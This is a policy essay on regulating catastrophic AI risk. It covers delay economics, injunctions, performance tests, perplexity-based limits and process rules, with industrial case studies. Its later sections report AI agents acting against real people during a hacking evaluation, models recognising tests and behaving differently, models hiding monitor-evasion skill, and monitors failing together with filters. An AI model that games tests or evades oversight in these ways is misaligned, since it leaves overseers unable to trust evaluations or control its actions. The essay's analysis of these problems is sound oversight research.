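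Competition raises that figure. If a rival would take half of the later earnings while the developer waited, waiting would be worth only $45 billion, and the developer would need more than $550 billion to wait. Society may lose nothing when a rival supplies the same service, so competition gives the developer a reason to hurry that society doesn't share.

A company that delays a release may also be unable to cancel it later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how businesses adopt AI, repeats a warning from the management scholars Adner and Levinthal that waiting counts as an option only if the decision-maker has a real choice at the end. A start-up that would collapse if it cancelled its main product has no such choice. It would probably release the system next year whatever the study showed, so the delay would cost money without protecting anyone.

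### Sunstein's precautionary principle

A regulator could require the wait instead. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay for an option to prevent it later. Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes the payment as a premium for freezing the status quo while new information arrives. He finds the same idea in the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes American agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them.

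In the worked case, the premium for waiting is the $10 billion that the developer would have earned this year. Waiting avoids the chance of a $1,000 billion loss, so it is worth the premium whenever that chance is above 1%. The principle is useful here because the regulator doesn't need an exact estimate of the risk, although experts on AI could easily disagree about whether a system's risk is above 1%.

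Critics object that delay can also do permanent harm. Suppose the system would discover treatments that save 9,000 lives in its first year. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $90 billion, so releasing now would be as good as waiting. Deaths during the delay would be as irreversible as deaths in a disaster. The OECD describes a similar conflict over climate change. Money spent on pollution controls can't be recovered if warming proves mild, but gases released during a delay keep warming the planet.

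The other objection is that nearly every choice is irreversible in some way, so a rule against irreversible choices would forbid both releasing the system and holding it back. The principle meets this objection better as a calculation of option value than as a ban. The regulator must then compare what each choice would rule out and consider what it could learn by waiting. The calculation is harder for losses that Sunstein calls unique, such as the extinction of a species, because people disagree about whether any sum of money could represent them.

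### How fast should a dangerous technology spread?

A government can also let a technology spread gradually. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a faster-improving new one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries won't be able to switch back. Before a disaster, an industry should adopt the new technology only if:

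extra output now > μ × λ × η × K

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, η is the chance that the industry couldn't switch back, and K is the long-run cost of being stuck. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so more industries should adopt the technology over time, starting with those where the damage would be smallest.

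Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years before it arrives if so, and a 50% chance that an industry couldn't switch back from the new technology. If the old technology's output grows by 2% a year and the new one's by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one's grows by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster because the possible damage grows with the technology's abilities. Most of the benefits also come later, so a short delay gives up relatively little. This result holds only when the damage would exceed what the technology produces.

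Companies that expect to bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too quickly. To correct this, Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing its use at a rate set for each industry, or barring it from the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. They think charging companies after a disaster would be equivalent to the tax in theory, but doubt that companies would believe the charge would be collected, since by then it couldn't change which technology anyone used. Private lawsuits partly address that doubt, because victims want compensation whether or not it changes anyone's behaviour.

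The long timetable depends on the strong assumption that society learns about the danger just from the passage of time, however few industries use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and also considers what happens if harms appear only in real use. In that case, faster adoption reveals problems sooner. If the government can reverse adoption, releasing the technology widely can be worthwhile even when it would lose money on average in the first year, because the government learns whether to continue.

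When adoption is permanent, Gans finds that a partial release can be best. The worked case shows why. Suppose the developer releases the system to a share x of users in the first year, x is also the chance that this exposes a hidden danger, and the permanent harm is proportional to the number of users. If no danger appears, everyone gets the system in the second year. The value in billions of dollars is:

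10x + 90 − 100 × [x² + (1 − x)]

The bracket covers the chance x that the danger appears and only the first users suffer, and the chance that it stays hidden and everyone suffers. Releasing the system to everyone at once is worth nothing, but starting with 55% of users is worth about $20 billion. If even a small release could cause the whole $1,000 billion disaster, as with a self-spreading computer worm, a partial release would be no better than not releasing the system.

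Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a company can expand a technology in each period, and raise the cap as evidence of safety arrives. A company that knows more than the regulator may choose to expand more slowly than the cap allows, and in their model society never does worse as a result. The cap gives the best guaranteed result even if the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly how much of the harm it ignores. But they assume that the company also loses when the technology proves harmful. A company that could profit from a harmful technology might expand up to the cap even after learning of the harm.

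Slowing down doesn't remove the danger from systems already in use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when to schedule an extra period of safety research. Scheduling it early protects more of the later development, but the lessons may go out of date as AI systems improve. In this model, postponing the research makes sense only if stronger systems would make it more productive and the early lessons would have gone out of date. Even then, the delay may expose people to too much danger.

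### Asking a court to stop a release

Courts can act before harm too, by issuing an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. A preliminary injunction preserves the situation until trial. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court required anyone seeking one to show four things:

- They are likely to win the case.
- They are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
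- The balance of hardship between the two sides favours them.
- The order is in the public interest.

Harm is legally irreparable if damages after trial wouldn't be an adequate remedy, which plainly covers death. In *Roland Machinery v. Dresser Industries* (1984), a federal appeals court said that damages may also be inadequate if the defendant could become insolvent before paying, or if the loss is too hard to measure. A disaster that caused more damage than the developer could pay for could therefore count as irreparable, even if the damage was only financial.

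The requirement that harm be "likely" is a bigger obstacle. In *Winter*, environmental groups said that naval sonar would injure whales and other marine mammals. The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court ruled that this standard was too lenient. Few judges would call a 10% chance of disaster likely, so a court might refuse to delay the release in the worked case even though the delay is worth $90 billion.

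Judge Richard Posner had proposed a test closer to the economists' reasoning in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A court should grant the injunction if:

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the claimant's chance of winning at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the claimant if the court refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court grants it. If the trial depended only on whether the system is harmful, P would be 10%. If the claimant could also represent everyone at risk, the left side would be $100 billion and the right side $9 billion, so the court should stop the release.

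A claimant can rarely sue on behalf of the general public, though. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom the police had choked asked a federal court to restrict the use of chokeholds. The Supreme Court held that he couldn't seek that order because he hadn't shown that the police were likely to choke him again. Someone who feared an AI disaster would also have to show a real threat to themselves, and they would have to learn about the release in time to challenge it. Federal rules normally require a private claimant to post security to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to have been wrongly granted. For a year's delay, that could be $10 billion, although judges can reduce the amount.

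Past incidents make an injunction easier to obtain. California alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI and can cite them as evidence that another is likely. Someone trying to prevent the first disaster of its kind has no past incidents to cite.

### When the first accident is the worst

Outcome-based rules also depend on learning from past accidents. Engineers can learn from each accident what to fix, insurers what to charge and judges what a careful company would have done. In 1954, two Comet airliners broke up in flight, killing 56 people. Investigators repeatedly pressurised a fuselage in a water tank until it failed, and traced the crashes to metal fatigue. The aviation industry survived the crashes, so manufacturers could apply that lesson to every later jet.

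This kind of learning requires small accidents to come first. Suppose a type of AI system causes nine small accidents for every disaster, in random order. The first accident then has a 10% chance of being a disaster. If courts and engineers need ten accidents to work out the right precautions, the chance that at least one of the ten is a disaster is 65%. With 99 small accidents for every disaster, that chance falls to about 10%.

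A period without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training more powerful models in an open letter. Koh and Sanguanmoo now consider that call premature, because more powerful systems have since caused no significant harm and taught people a great deal. Their argument is fair for dangers that would have appeared by now, but on Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, three years without a disaster lower the chance that one is coming only from 20% to about 18%.

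Even a clear lesson may come too late to use. Gans warns that by the time a harm appears, one design may be so dominant that switching to a safer one is difficult. He mentions research suggesting that military priorities steered nuclear power towards reactors that weren't the safest or most efficient. He suggests funding alternative AI designs before anyone knows whether they will be needed. Gradual release would also help, since a fault in a model with 10,000 users will usually do less damage than the same fault in a model with a billion. It wouldn't help with a model that can design a pandemic virus, because a single user could cause a pandemic.

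## Can safety performance be measured before the harm happens?

A government that can't risk a first accident can set a performance standard, which requires a company to show beforehand that its product is safe enough. The standard works without a victim, proof of who caused the harm, or a defendant able to pay, but someone has to measure the risk. If the law prohibited any release with a chance of disaster above 0.5%, the developer with $20 billion in assets would have to buy the $200 million precaution it had refused, or withhold the model.

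### Goal, measure, threshold and test

A regulator writing a performance standard has to choose a goal, something to measure, a threshold and a test. In the American standard for medicine bottles, the goal is to stop small children from poisoning themselves, the measure is the share of children who can't open the bottle, and the threshold is 80%. In the test, children under five get ten minutes to try to open the bottle, with a demonstration halfway through.

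A manufacturer may use any bottle cap that passes the test. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, points out that design standards often discourage or outlaw new methods, but also warns that agencies don't always make clear what would satisfy a performance standard. The bottle test avoids that problem because anyone can count how many children opened the bottle.

Regulators can define, measure and monitor the performance of a child-resistant bottle, as Coglianese requires, yet the early standards still went wrong. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) recounts that many adults couldn't open the bottles either, so once they got the cap off they left it off, which increased the risk to children. Regulators took years to produce a standard that also required adults to be able to open the bottle.

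Early crash tests for air bags used a dummy the size of an average man, and some of the air bags that passed were powerful enough to kill children and small adults. Regulators could correct both this test and the flawed bottle standard because car crashes and poisonings happen often enough for people to notice a pattern.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, a statistician sets that chance at 5%:

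(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

So after n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it makes very low failure rates expensive to prove:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

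If one failure occurs during testing, showing a one-in-a-million failure rate takes about 4.7 million trials instead of 3 million. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli applied this kind of reasoning to aircraft control software, which engineers want to fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing that would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

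For the developer, each release is one trial. It would take about 600 releases without a disaster to show that the chance of one was below 0.5% per release, and a failure during the test would be the disaster the standard was meant to prevent.

A chatbot's everyday failures are much easier to test for. If a simulated conversation costs ten cents, three million cost $300,000, which a frontier developer can easily afford. Recognising failures is harder. Nobody can read three million conversations, so the developer would probably have another AI model grade them. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, people must check about 3,000 false alarms. If it misses half the real failures, the developer needs twice as many trials to support the same claim.

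The trials must also resemble real use. The rule of three holds only if future users behave like the simulated ones, but some real users will search for the rare phrasing that gets past the safeguards and then share it. A new version of the model may fail in different ways, so the developer can't assume that the old version's results still apply.

### What 270 million miles can show

The safety of driverless cars is much easier to measure, because people crash often enough to provide a comparison. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, analysed more than 270 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver up to June 2026. It found that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

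A difference that large is unlikely to be luck. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, Waymo's cars had about 180, and chance would normally change that number by only about 15% in either direction. The result depends more on the comparison than on chance. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result could change if the people it compared its cars with drove on different kinds of roads, or if they left more or fewer minor crashes unreported than it assumed.

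The statistical problem remains for deaths because they are so rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than American drivers. Waymo has driven about that far, so its record provides a lot of evidence about injuries but still rather little about deaths.

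On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

The two facts are compatible because an average over 270 million miles hardly changes when a few cars misread a road closure. A standard based only on injuries per mile would have let those cars keep driving. But a car that drives into a work zone at freeway speed could kill several people, and California could act on the behaviour because officials knew this. An agency can judge danger this way, without measuring harm, only where it understands how the accident would happen.

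### Leaky buildings

New Zealand adopted a building standard that set results nobody could check in time. Its Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed construction rules with a performance-based code. Outside walls had to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness", and structural parts had to last at least 50 years. Builders could choose their own methods, and owners could hire private certifiers instead of council inspectors to approve the work.

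Many builders chose sealed plaster-style cladding with no drained gap behind it, often on houses without eaves. From the mid-1990s they also used framing timber without the usual chemical treatment against rot. Water got in through small cracks, couldn't get out, and rotted the frames. In 2009, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

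The walls of a new house were dry when an inspector visited, and no one could watch a new kind of wall for 50 years before approving it. Approval therefore rested on predictions by people who had little evidence and sometimes a commercial reason to be optimistic. In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), the political scientist Peter May blamed the failure largely on weak accountability, since the new system gave builders and certifiers more freedom without making anyone clearly answerable for the results.

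Some owners found the rot too late to sue, because the law generally barred claims more than ten years after the building work. The government later made a partial return to design standards for a problem that engineers by then understood. Its more specific guidance included treated timber and a drained gap behind riskier kinds of cladding.

### Volkswagen's two sets of behaviour

Volkswagen's diesel cars broke a standard that looked much stronger. American law set a numerical limit on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and laboratories could measure them accurately. Resources' *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions* explains that some of the company's engines couldn't meet the limit without losing performance. Volkswagen therefore installed software that recognised a laboratory test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and then turned the pollution controls fully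 on. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* compares this to "teaching to the test" in schools. A company that is free to choose how it cuts pollution can also look for a cheaper way to pass the test without cutting it. Congress and regulators had foreseen this, and the law already prohibited "defeat devices", but a ban on cheating works only if somebody can detect the cheating. Researchers from West Virginia University detected it by fitting portable equipment to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

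Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* describes a similar, earlier case, brought in 1998 against the leading makers of heavy truck engines. Their engines met the limit in the official test, but the software switched to a dirtier, fuel-saving mode during steady highway driving. The manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, a record for the Environmental Protection Agency at the time. Volkswagen's bill came to $14.7 billion. The earlier penalty evidently didn't deter every manufacturer, and the agency still relied heavily on laboratory tests whose conditions manufacturers all knew in advance.

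### Adding up the ways a reactor can fail

Nuclear regulators have set numerical goals for accidents that they hope never to see. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying suddenly in an accident. Americans' yearly risk from all other accidents was then about five in 10,000, so the goal worked out to a yearly limit of about five in ten million. The commission also uses a simpler benchmark, that a reactor's core should be severely damaged no more than once in 10,000 years of operation.

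A nuclear regulator can't confirm by waiting that core damage happens less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. By the rule of three, confirming this with 95% confidence would take 30,000 years of reactor operation without core damage, or more than 300 years for a fleet of 95 reactors. Engineers instead use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a chain of smaller failures that they can count.

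For example, suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply once in 20 years. Each of its two backup generators has a 2% chance of failing to start, and if both fail there is a 10% chance that workers can't restore power before the core overheats:

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.000002 a year, or once in 500,000 years

Engineers can estimate the 2% from experience because plants test their generators often, even though nobody has 500,000 years of accident records. They repeat the calculation for every other chain of events they can think of and add up the results.

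Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the generators fail independently. If there is also a 0.2% chance that one event, such as a flood, disables both at once, the expected frequency rises sixfold, to about once in 83,000 years. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. Even a careful study of each generator on its own would not have revealed the risk of losing several to the same event.

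The method therefore needs a system whose parts people understand, records of how often those parts fail, and a fairly complete list of the ways failures can combine. Even with these advantages, the government's early estimate of how often cores would be damaged proved far too low. The commission uses its goals to guide its other rules, and doesn't let a plant operate merely because the total is low enough.

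### Trying the same sum on AI

A regulator could easily set a similar goal for AI. Human extinction would kill everyone, so the nuclear limit of five in ten million would cap the chance of extinction at one in two million a year. Suppose a developer estimates that criminals will make 1,000 serious attempts a year to get its model's help with a catastrophic attack. A filter on the model's answers misses 1% of attempts, a separate monitor misses 1% of those that get past the filter, and an attempt that gets past both has a 1% chance of ending in disaster. The expected number of disasters is then 0.001 a year, or one every 1,000 years.

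If everything that gets past the filter also gets past the monitor, the figure becomes one in ten years. This is quite possible when a developer builds both from the same underlying model. The final 1% is even less certain, because there is no record of past attempts to estimate it from, and a tenfold error in it changes the answer tenfold. Unlike generators, criminals also change their methods when one fails.

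In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept that risk estimates aren't yet reliable enough to be the direct basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release. They suggest developers use the estimates to help choose capability thresholds, then base their decisions mainly on what the model can do. A capability evaluation might test whether a model can break into a simulated company network or solve problems that arise when growing a virus.

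Capability is easier to measure than risk, but it is only a stand-in for harm. A model can do well in an exam about viruses and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Underestimating a model is more worrying, and tests can't rule it out, because they can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. A model may fail a hacking test because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, then succeed a month after release when somebody writes better software around it.

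Realistic tests can also be dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave AI agents internet access during a hacking evaluation so they would have the tools a real attacker has. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people outside the test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations and resumed most of its testing about two months after reporting the incident, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Cutting off internet access makes a test safer but less like the real conditions the regulator wants to know about.

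AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models often identify a situation as a likely test, which weakens good behaviour in a test as evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Volkswagen's cars posed a similar problem, but its engineers wrote the "defeat device" software that recognised emissions tests, and investigators could find it and prove what it was for. A model can learn during training to tell tests from real use without anyone at the company intending it, so there would be nobody to punish under a ban on defeat devices.

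Tests on real roads exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, and the nearest equivalent for AI is to examine samples of what models do for actual users. This should work well for common failures such as bad medical advice, provided that the developer protects users' privacy. But developers can't safely rely on real use to discover whether a model would help with a biological attack. Whether the law should require developers to run any of these evaluations is a question about process requirements, but requiring an evaluation doesn't expand what it can measure.

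### A limit on how well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a measure that doesn't depend on how a model behaves in a test. Frontier models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next piece of a text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress at this task drives most other advances in AI. He is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he wants developers to compare their models by perplexity:

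perplexity = exp( −average of ln p )

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call log-perplexity or pretraining loss, and lower values of either measure are better.

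Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Of the four things a performance standard needs, the proposal therefore has a goal and a measure, but no threshold or agreed test.

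The measure gives one number for general ability, so nobody has to guess which dangerous skill will appear next. A model that detects it is being tested would probably have little chance to distort the score, because the score comes from raw predictions made before the later training that shapes the model's behaviour.

Log-perplexity can also be tracked over time. OpenAI published scores for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the evaluator METR that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when it reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7. OpenAI's models would take about 11 months to cross that range at the older pace, but less than seven weeks at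 the newer one, which leaves little time to debate a threshold.

Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be, which is the main weakness of perplexity as a safety standard. Traffic engineers can set a speed limit because they know how speed affects the chance of killing a pedestrian, but nobody knows how perplexity relates to the chance of an AI disaster. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

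Comparing companies is also hard because their models split text into pieces, called tokens, in different ways. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose one model splits a passage into 130 tokens with an average loss of 0.7, and another splits it into 182 tokens with an average loss of 0.5. Both predict the passage equally well, with a total loss of 91, but the second looks much closer to a limit set per token. Dividing the total loss by the passage's length instead of its number of tokens would fix this. OpenAI staff replied that an adjustment would be easy, though the companies would still have to agree on which passage to use.

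### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool" but gave three reasons why it would make a poor limit by itself.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Much recent progress has come from the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to OpenAI's proposal, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz likewise sees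 little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. Making a model look less capable than it is would be easier than making cars look cleaner than they are, as Volkswagen did. Zach Stein-Perlman made the same point in reply to Davidmanheim, who answered that most other plausible measures would be even easier to game. They can both be right, because perplexity may be fairly reliable while companies use it for research and become less reliable when it determines what they are allowed to build.

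The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds Anthropic's worry that companies could spend the time at the limit finding better ways to train, then move well past the old limit as soon as it rose.

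These objections count against using perplexity alone, which Pachocki hadn't proposed. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, how much it speeds up AI research, and how well it can evade monitoring. The first two measures would cover much of what loss misses. The third measures the danger more directly, but a model that is good at evading monitors may also be good at hiding that skill from testers.

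## Do design and process requirements prevent disasters?

If no test can show how dangerous a model is, a government can instead tell the developer which precautions to take, or make the developer work them out and write them down. Whether the developer buys the $200 million precaution then depends less on the damages it expects to pay and more on whether an official knows enough to demand the precaution or notice that it is missing.

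| Tool | What the company must do | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Design mandate | Install a named safeguard | Which safeguard works, and whether it will still work next year |
| Process requirement | Assess its risks, write a plan and follow it | Whether the plan is sound and whether staff follow it |
| Safety case | Argue, with evidence, that its system is safe enough | Where the argument could be wrong |
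| Licence | Wait for permission | Whatever the licence depends on, and when to refuse |

Regulators need to know less about a company's hazards to write process requirements than to write design mandates. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) explains that catastrophic risks often arise from combinations of conditions specific to one company or site, which a regulator can't know about in advance. The regulator must still be able to audit the company, and the company must be able to plan well.

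A safety case starts with a claim, such as that a model won't help a beginner make a pathogen. The developer divides this into smaller claims, perhaps that the model lacks the necessary knowledge or that a filter would block dangerous answers, and attaches evidence to each. Reviewers look for dangers the developer left out and claims the evidence doesn't support. A company can satisfy many process requirements by completing every step, regardless of what the steps reveal, whereas a safety case fails if the evidence doesn't support its conclusion. For AI, much of that evidence would come from capability tests, which can't prove that a model lacks an ability.

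Licensing can protect people from a danger that the regulator hasn't thought of, because the company must show that its product is safe. In 1960, an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. The law let a new drug go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing it, kept objecting because the safety evidence was weak, and later because some users abroad had developed nerve damage. She didn't know that thalidomide caused birth defects. By the time doctors established this in late 1961, it had harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States.

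Kelsey's refusal is among the clearest cases of a requirement for advance permission preventing a disaster. But the proof that she was right came from countries that had already allowed the drug. AI developers often release a model in most of the world on the same day, so a regulator that delayed the release everywhere would have no other country's experience to learn from.

### Planning to pollute less

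The best statistical evidence on process requirements concerns toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws that made manufacturing plants review their production and write goals and procedures for reducing risk. The laws didn't say how much pollution a plant had to cut, or how. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used records from just over 31,000 plants to compare those that had to plan with those that didn't. The plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases more, and were more likely to change their production to create less waste.

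But plants report their own releases, so part of the difference could come from a change in reporting. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution-prevention plans, notes that regulators' ability to monitor pollution could raise or lower the releases plants report, depending on how well regulators can verify the figures.

Even so, Bennear's results suggest that requiring a company to plan can change what it does, even when the law sets no target. But a planning law alone would probably have less effect on an AI developer than on a factory, because a factory can save money by wasting less solvent, while fixing a danger in a model usually means spending money or delaying a release.

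### Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon

On 6 July 1988, the night crew on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day crew had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 men died. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. The platform also had a system of written permits to prevent this kind of mistake, but the night crew never saw the permit for the missing valve.

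Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that inspections like that one were too superficial to test whether a platform was safe. On his recommendation, Britain made each operator write a safety case that identified everything that could cause a major accident and showed how the operator controlled those dangers. An operator can't run a platform until the regulator accepts its case. The government also moved responsibility for offshore safety from the energy department, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive.

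No accident on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened on a British platform since. That is encouraging but proves little. The industry had operated in British waters for about 24 years before the disaster. If such disasters happened once every 24 years on average, there would still be about a 20% chance of none in the 38 years since.

American regulators relied more on detailed technical rules and on approving companies' documents. In April 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and released millions of barrels of oil. The Minerals Management Service had approved BP's drilling permits, and had approved its exploration plan without a detailed environmental review. BP's spill response plan discussed protecting walruses, which don't live in the Gulf, and listed contact details for a wildlife expert who had died years earlier. Other oil companies' plans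 contained much of the same text.

On the day of the explosion, managers were visiting the rig to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work. A good record on falls and crushed fingers was weak evidence about the chance of a blowout. The threat of damages hadn't prevented the disaster either, although BP could pay and eventually spent more than $60 billion. Afterwards, the government made offshore companies adopt safety management systems. It also broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had been collecting royalties from the companies it regulated.

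### Why the evidence is weak for every kind of rule

The National Academies' committee studied pipelines and offshore oil and gas in four countries. It concluded that management requirements should make catastrophes less likely, but that the reduction "may not be provable empirically". It found too little systematic research to say which kind of rule works best for which problem.

It is hard to tell whether new rules prevent disasters, both because disasters are rare and because governments usually tighten the rules straight after one, when a quiet period would probably follow anyway. Governments also tend to change several things at once, as Britain did when it introduced safety cases and a new regulator together. The same problems make it hard to judge the effect of liability, since a decade without a disaster after a huge court award could also be luck.

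One partial remedy is to count smaller events that could lead to a disaster, such as gas leaks on a platform. The committee recommends such counts for monitoring whether rules work, but warns that they may not track the risk of disaster closely enough to serve as legally binding targets. An AI regulator could count the times a model escaped from a test environment, if developers had to report them.

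### Ignorance, box-ticking and capture

Critics of advance requirements first argue that officials don't know enough to choose the right safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers in deciding which AI safeguards to demand. The reporting duties they favour avoid this problem, because officials can write them without knowing which safeguards work. However, a vague duty makes it harder for a company to know when it has done enough, and Coglianese and Lazer note the "degree of ambiguity" about what counts as good management.

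A company may also produce the documents without properly analysing the risks. In 2006, a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the fleet the year before. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found the safety case full of errors, largely because its writers assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. Better review can catch some of these failures, but only if the reviewers have enough time and expertise to challenge the company.

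Expert reviewers are scarce, and many will have worked for the companies they review or hope to work for them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing California's frontier AI law, discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives AI incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves can give a regulator useful knowledge, but also staff with divided loyalties.

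Companies can also influence the law before any regulator applies it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that California's law lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Companies can also lobby legislatures to limit lawsuits.

Rules for AI may go out of date quickly. The main laws identify powerful models partly by the amount of computation used in training, so a developer that finds a more efficient method can build an equally capable model that falls below the threshold. Process requirements stay current longer than design mandates because a developer can revise its safety plan without waiting for a new law, although the threshold still needs updating.

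The objection that regulation slows innovation is strongest against licensing. After thalidomide, Congress required drug companies to prove that their products were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the change had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans, though critics replied that the decline had begun earlier. Patients who die waiting for a drug are much less visible than patients injured by one, so a licensing agency has a reason to be too cautious. Requiring companies to write and publish a plan hinders innovation far less, especially when the rule applies only to those with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

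### The incentive not to investigate

Ramakrishnan argues for advance duties even if officials know less than developers. Society depends on frontier developers to discover what their models might do, because they have most of the experts, computing power and unreleased models. But the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from looking, because victims can use the findings as evidence.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that will cause $1 billion of harm. A $5 million investigation would find the flaw, and $200 million of work would then prevent half the harm. If victims had the company's findings, their chance of winning in court would rise from 10% to 60%.

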